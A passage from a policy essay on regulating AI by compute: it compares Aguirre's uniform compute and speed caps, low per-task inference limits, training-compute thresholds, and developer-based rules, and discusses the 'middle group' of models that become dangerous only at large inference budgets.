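Setting a budget for each class of model requires repeated capability tests and a way to prove which model handled a task. A uniform inference limit would apply the same number to every model, so nobody would have to classify them. It seems useful mainly as a very high ceiling or as a trigger for a light duty such as record-keeping. A model-only rule, which would put duties on dangerous models however much compute a task uses, removes the need to meter tasks and is harder to argue against. Its main weakness is a middle group of models that become dangerous only with large inference budgets.

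### Aguirre's caps

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has proposed uniform limits in some detail. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with two caps that apply to every AI system:

- the total compute that goes into any output may not exceed 10^27 FLOP;
- the speed at which a system computes may not exceed 10^20 FLOP/s.

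Companies would also report the compute used to train and operate any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre treats the caps as starting values that an international agency could later lower or raise.

His accounting is unusually broad because an output's total covers every computation that could have changed it, including the training of every model involved. If one model wrote training data or input for another, the first model's training compute counts too, and the tally continues back to the most recent point where a human made a significant change. A distilled student's total therefore includes its teacher's. Trial models that a human discards do not count.

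This answers some questions that a simple per-task limit leaves open, such as how to treat a task split between models. It also has odd results. If a model trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP summarises an answer from another model of the same size, the summary exceeds the cap, although neither model exceeds it alone.

The total adds training and inference FLOP directly, so inference rarely affects whether it exceeds the cap. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP could use another 9 × 10^26 on a single output before reaching 10^27. That is about 500 trillion tokens for the reference model in the earlier worked example, so the cap would not restrict ordinary use of any model. It works almost like a limit on training, and Aguirre's table of risk tiers states the 10^27 figure as a training limit, which leaves total inference uncapped.

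For the same reason, the cap would miss nearly all the runs that a per-task threshold is meant to catch. It is hundreds of billions of times the reference model's required budget. Aguirre doesn't claim that the cap would catch them. He calls a compute limit "a somewhat blunt tool" and uses the caps as a backstop to other measures, including strict liability for the most dangerous systems and licences that depend on how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is. His plan therefore classifies systems as well as capping compute.

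### A limit low enough to catch dangerous runs

A uniform limit could instead equal the smallest budget at which any available model reaches the capability of concern. No single model could then reach that capability without triggering the duty. The authority would not need to know which model ran, so mislabelling weights or hiding distillation would not help anyone evade the limit. Verification would also be simpler. Aguirre describes chips that need new permission after performing a licensed amount of computation, whereas Ansari thinks that proof of which model ran is two to three years away.

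A limit set for the strongest model is safe for all the others only if no weaker model needs fewer FLOP. A small model can need fewer when its answers are easy to check or when it uses few of its parameters for each token. To set one safe limit, the regulator would have to test many models to find the lowest required budget and repeat the search as models improved, which is much of the work a uniform limit was supposed to avoid.

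The larger drawback is that the limit would restrict harmless use. In the worked example, the limit would be about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, and the table shows how much of it three ordinary jobs would use on different models. The figures exclude attention, which would raise them further for agents.

| Model | Chat answer (500 tokens) | Long reasoning (10,000 tokens) | Agent run (1 million tokens processed in full) |
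|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 5% | 5 times the limit |
| Dense, 8 billion parameters | 0.4% | 8% | 8 times the limit |
| Dense, 91 billion parameters | 5% | 91% | 91 times the limit |
| Dense, 913 billion parameters (reference) | 46% | 9 times the limit | 913 times the limit |

Chat would be unaffected, but agent work would cross the limit on every model, including an 8-billion-parameter one that probably plateaus far below the capability of concern. The share of ordinary use over the limit depends on how often people run agents and on which models. Providers could calculate that share from the token counts they already keep.

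Whether these false alarms matter depends on what exceeding the limit triggers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) suggests that cruder proxies for risk should trigger less burdensome and less definitive requirements. By that principle, because FLOP per task is a very crude proxy when the model is unknown, a low uniform limit could justify an automatic log entry but would be a poor basis for a ban or a human review.

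The case for a uniform limit would be much stronger if dangerous tasks needed far more compute than harmless ones on every model. The 30-million-token minimum for the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company attack is slight evidence that they do, but longer software tasks also take more tokens. A limit based on that minimum would separate long tasks from short ones, and many long tasks are harmless.

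### A cap on speed

A cap on compute per second shares one problem with a cap on total compute, because at any given rate of compute the 8-billion-parameter model generates over 100 times as many tokens per second as the reference model.

A cap on FLOP/s also doesn't limit the total compute used on a task, because a user can run the task for longer. Suppose a task needs 6 × 10^18 FLOP. A cluster running at a hundredth of Aguirre's cap would finish it in six seconds. To keep a full day's work on one task below 2 × 10^15 FLOP, the cap would have to be about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. The reference model would then write roughly one token every 80 seconds.

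A speed cap makes more sense when the danger depends partly on how fast AI works. It could slow an attack that has to succeed before defenders respond, or limit how many agents work together at once. One of Aguirre's aims is to stop AI from operating too quickly. But the cap does little to stop someone who wants a single dangerous answer and can wait a week for it.

At Aguirre's level, a speed cap would also restrict ordinary use of weak models much less than a low limit on total compute. His cap equals the combined speed of about 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed. He suggests measuring a system's rate by the speed of the cluster that runs it, so a provider that answered millions of unrelated questions on a cluster of that size would reach the cap even if each answer used very little compute. But the provider could presumably divide the cluster, since one copy of a model needs far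 fewer chips. Aguirre describes chips that connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would let an inspector confirm the division.

### Whether a budget adds anything once models are classified

One argument for regulating models alone is that, for the most and least capable models, the model's class is enough to decide whether to regulate it, and a budget only adds paperwork. A frontier model may reach the capability of concern in its first answer, so a budget exempts almost none of its use. A small model that plateaus early is harmless at any budget. Regulating models alone also means that nobody has to define a task, add up pieces that several providers handled, or monitor individual queries. Private users of open-weight models can ignore a budget anyway.

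A per-task compute limit can matter only for the middle group of models, which become dangerous with more compute than ordinary use takes but no more than someone might actually use. A rule based on the model alone must either treat these models as safe and miss their long runs, or treat them as dangerous and cover all their ordinary use as well.

Covering middle-group models is often reasonable. If the duty is to test the model once, publish a report and protect the weights, its cost does not grow with the number of tasks, but the cost of duties that apply to each run does. Suppose a provider handles 10 million tasks a day on a middle-group model, and 1 in 10,000 exceeds the model's required budget, the amount of compute at which it becomes dangerous. Requiring human review only for tasks above that budget would cut the number of reviews from 10 million a day to 1,000. Providers could also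 avoid review altogether by selling the model with a limit below that budget. The regulator needs little extra work to find the budget, because the tests that show a model belongs in the middle group also reveal it.

Price is the best argument against treating the middle group separately. In the worked example, the weakest model needed at most about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 70% of its peak rate, that costs less than $3. Spending so little is not a sign of unusual intent, so a regulator would do better to treat such a model as dangerous. A budget is more informative when the required compute is expensive, as it was for GPT-6 Astra's costlier solutions to open mathematics problems.

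### How large the middle group is, and whether it lasts

The size of the group depends on how much training compute extra inference can replace. By Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates, the group extends below the first model that is dangerous in ordinary use by about one order of magnitude of training compute on most language tasks, two on tasks that need step-by-step reasoning, and three to four on tasks where answers are easy to check. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites a lecture in which the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown compared the gain from reasoning to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. That would make the group wider still, though it is a developer's claim about its own method.

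A band of that width can contain many models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted nearly 40 organisations with models above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024. If the worked example were accurate, each organisation's strongest model would have been in the middle group for reasoning tasks, and none of those models would have been dangerous in ordinary use. A model-only rule would have had to cover all of them or none.

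Measured results are more mixed. McFadyen and colleagues found modest differences in token use among models able to solve a hacking challenge, which suggests that the middle group is small and supports the model-only rule. But models solved some of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tasks only after their budget rose fivefold, so they were in the middle group for those tasks.

A model leaves the group only if developers improve it, but for a fixed capability the frontier seems to pass through the group quickly. Heim and Koessler put growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. With the algorithmic progress that *GATE* cites, effective training compute grows roughly 7- to 10-fold a year, so the frontier crosses a tenfold band in 12 to 15 months.

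The institute's time horizons lead to a similar estimate. Giving models 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million lengthened the frontier horizon by nearly three doublings. At the smaller budget, each doubling took about five months, so a frontier model with the larger budget could do what models with the smaller budget would do about 14 months later. The two estimates measure different things, so their agreement may be partly luck.

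A year is long enough for a budget to be useful, and the group would not be empty afterwards, because smaller and cheaper models reach the same capability later and the newest frontier models enter the group for harder capabilities. The gap between the horizons at the two budgets has also been widening, at least for the kinds of task the institute tests. Larger budgets may bring little improvement where checking an answer takes weeks, as with laboratory work, and the model-only rule would then lose almost nothing there. Testing models at several budgets on biology tasks would help to settle this. If the required budgets turned out to be either very small or infinite, a budget rule would be hard to justify in that field.

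### Training compute as a first filter

Regulating models alone still requires a way to choose which models to regulate. Heim and Koessler defend using training compute only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, and capability tests would then determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this filter to the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the platforms that have to assess their risks.

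They list six advantages of training compute. It correlates with capability, is cheap to calculate, is hard to reduce without weakening the model, can be estimated before training, can be checked by outsiders such as cloud companies, and rises with a developer's resources. They estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold spares small companies. Inference compute on one task lacks several of these advantages, because nobody knows it until the task runs, a user can split the task, and 10^17 FLOP costs only a few cents.

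Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that training compute can do even this job. Her reasons include the following:

- Small models improved very quickly. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.
- Scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's error from its training compute, do not reliably predict its performance on particular tasks.
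- Laws do not say how to count models that divide work among experts, or systems that combine several models.
- Better use of compute after training brings large gains that the threshold ignores.

The leaderboard comparison is a weaker argument against a filter than it looks, because it sorts models by parameters rather than training compute and compares models from different dates. It shows that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, which Heim and Koessler accept, but not that models with less training compute match the best models of the same date. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by the newsletter Transformer when GPT-4 was current, argued that the strongest language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear there first. The hacking results fit this argument fairly well, since the newest models gained the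 most from large budgets.

Hooker's point about gains after training is harder to dismiss. She cites the same research as Heim and Koessler, which puts such gains at 5 to 20 times. She concludes that the threshold measures the wrong thing, while they would count only pre-training compute and allow for later gains when choosing the threshold and testing the model. A regulator who feared a 20-fold gain could lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 5 × 10^23, which would just include gpt-oss-20b. For tasks whose answers are easy to check, a 10,000-fold allowance would lower the same threshold to 10^21, which would exclude few models.

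Their case for counting only pre-training has also weakened. They wrote that later training usually used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates that later training took 10% to 20% of the whole training budget, and Ord estimated that Grok 4's post-training used about 10^26 FLOP.

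Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5% to 10%. The EU similarly sets its poverty line at 60% of median income. Hooker's threshold would adjust automatically and give regulators a predictable workload, but a model's danger does not depend on its rank. If half of all models could help to build a weapon, regulators would still examine at most the top 10%. Applying a percentile cutoff to tasks would be worse, because it would flag the same share of runs every day whether or not any were dangerous.

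Evaluators could help decide between these views by giving a sample of models below the training threshold large inference budgets and good tools, then counting how many reach the capability of concern. If almost none do, the threshold is a good enough filter. If many do, Hooker is right that it fails, and an index that includes performance at large inference budgets would be a better first step.

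### Regulating companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these measurements by regulating developers rather than models. Their illustrative wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current year. A covered company might have to report regularly on major new capabilities in any of its models or systems. The regulator would not need to count training FLOP or decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

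A rule about the company covers some cases that are awkward for compute thresholds, including internal runs with budgets that no customer could buy. It also covers two cases that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise. The first is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a vetoed California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The second is hundreds of small models working in parallel, which they question is any safer than one large model.

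A developer might try to evade regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, for example in banking, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few firms. They count five to ten frontier developers in the United States.

They think a more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. A company rule would then be necessary but might not be enough, and they say they have no very good answer to the remaining risk. This could happen through the middle group, because a smaller developer's model may become dangerous when a user gives it a large budget. A user can also combine models from two companies, and neither company would see the whole task. Caputo expects many more companies to produce frontier models if progress comes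 to depend less on huge pre-training runs, and more of those companies would then fall below the spending line.

The law could require covered companies to test their models at the largest inference budget they offer and to set per-task limits for their customers, without specifying a number of FLOP. This would be enough if only the biggest spenders' models had dangerous capabilities, even when other models were run with large budgets. Regulators could check this by measuring how long smaller developers' models take to reach a capability that a covered company has reported, at any budget a determined user could afford. A lag of several years would leave time to prepare other defences, but if the lag is closer to one year, the law would also need to cover models and budgets outside those companies.
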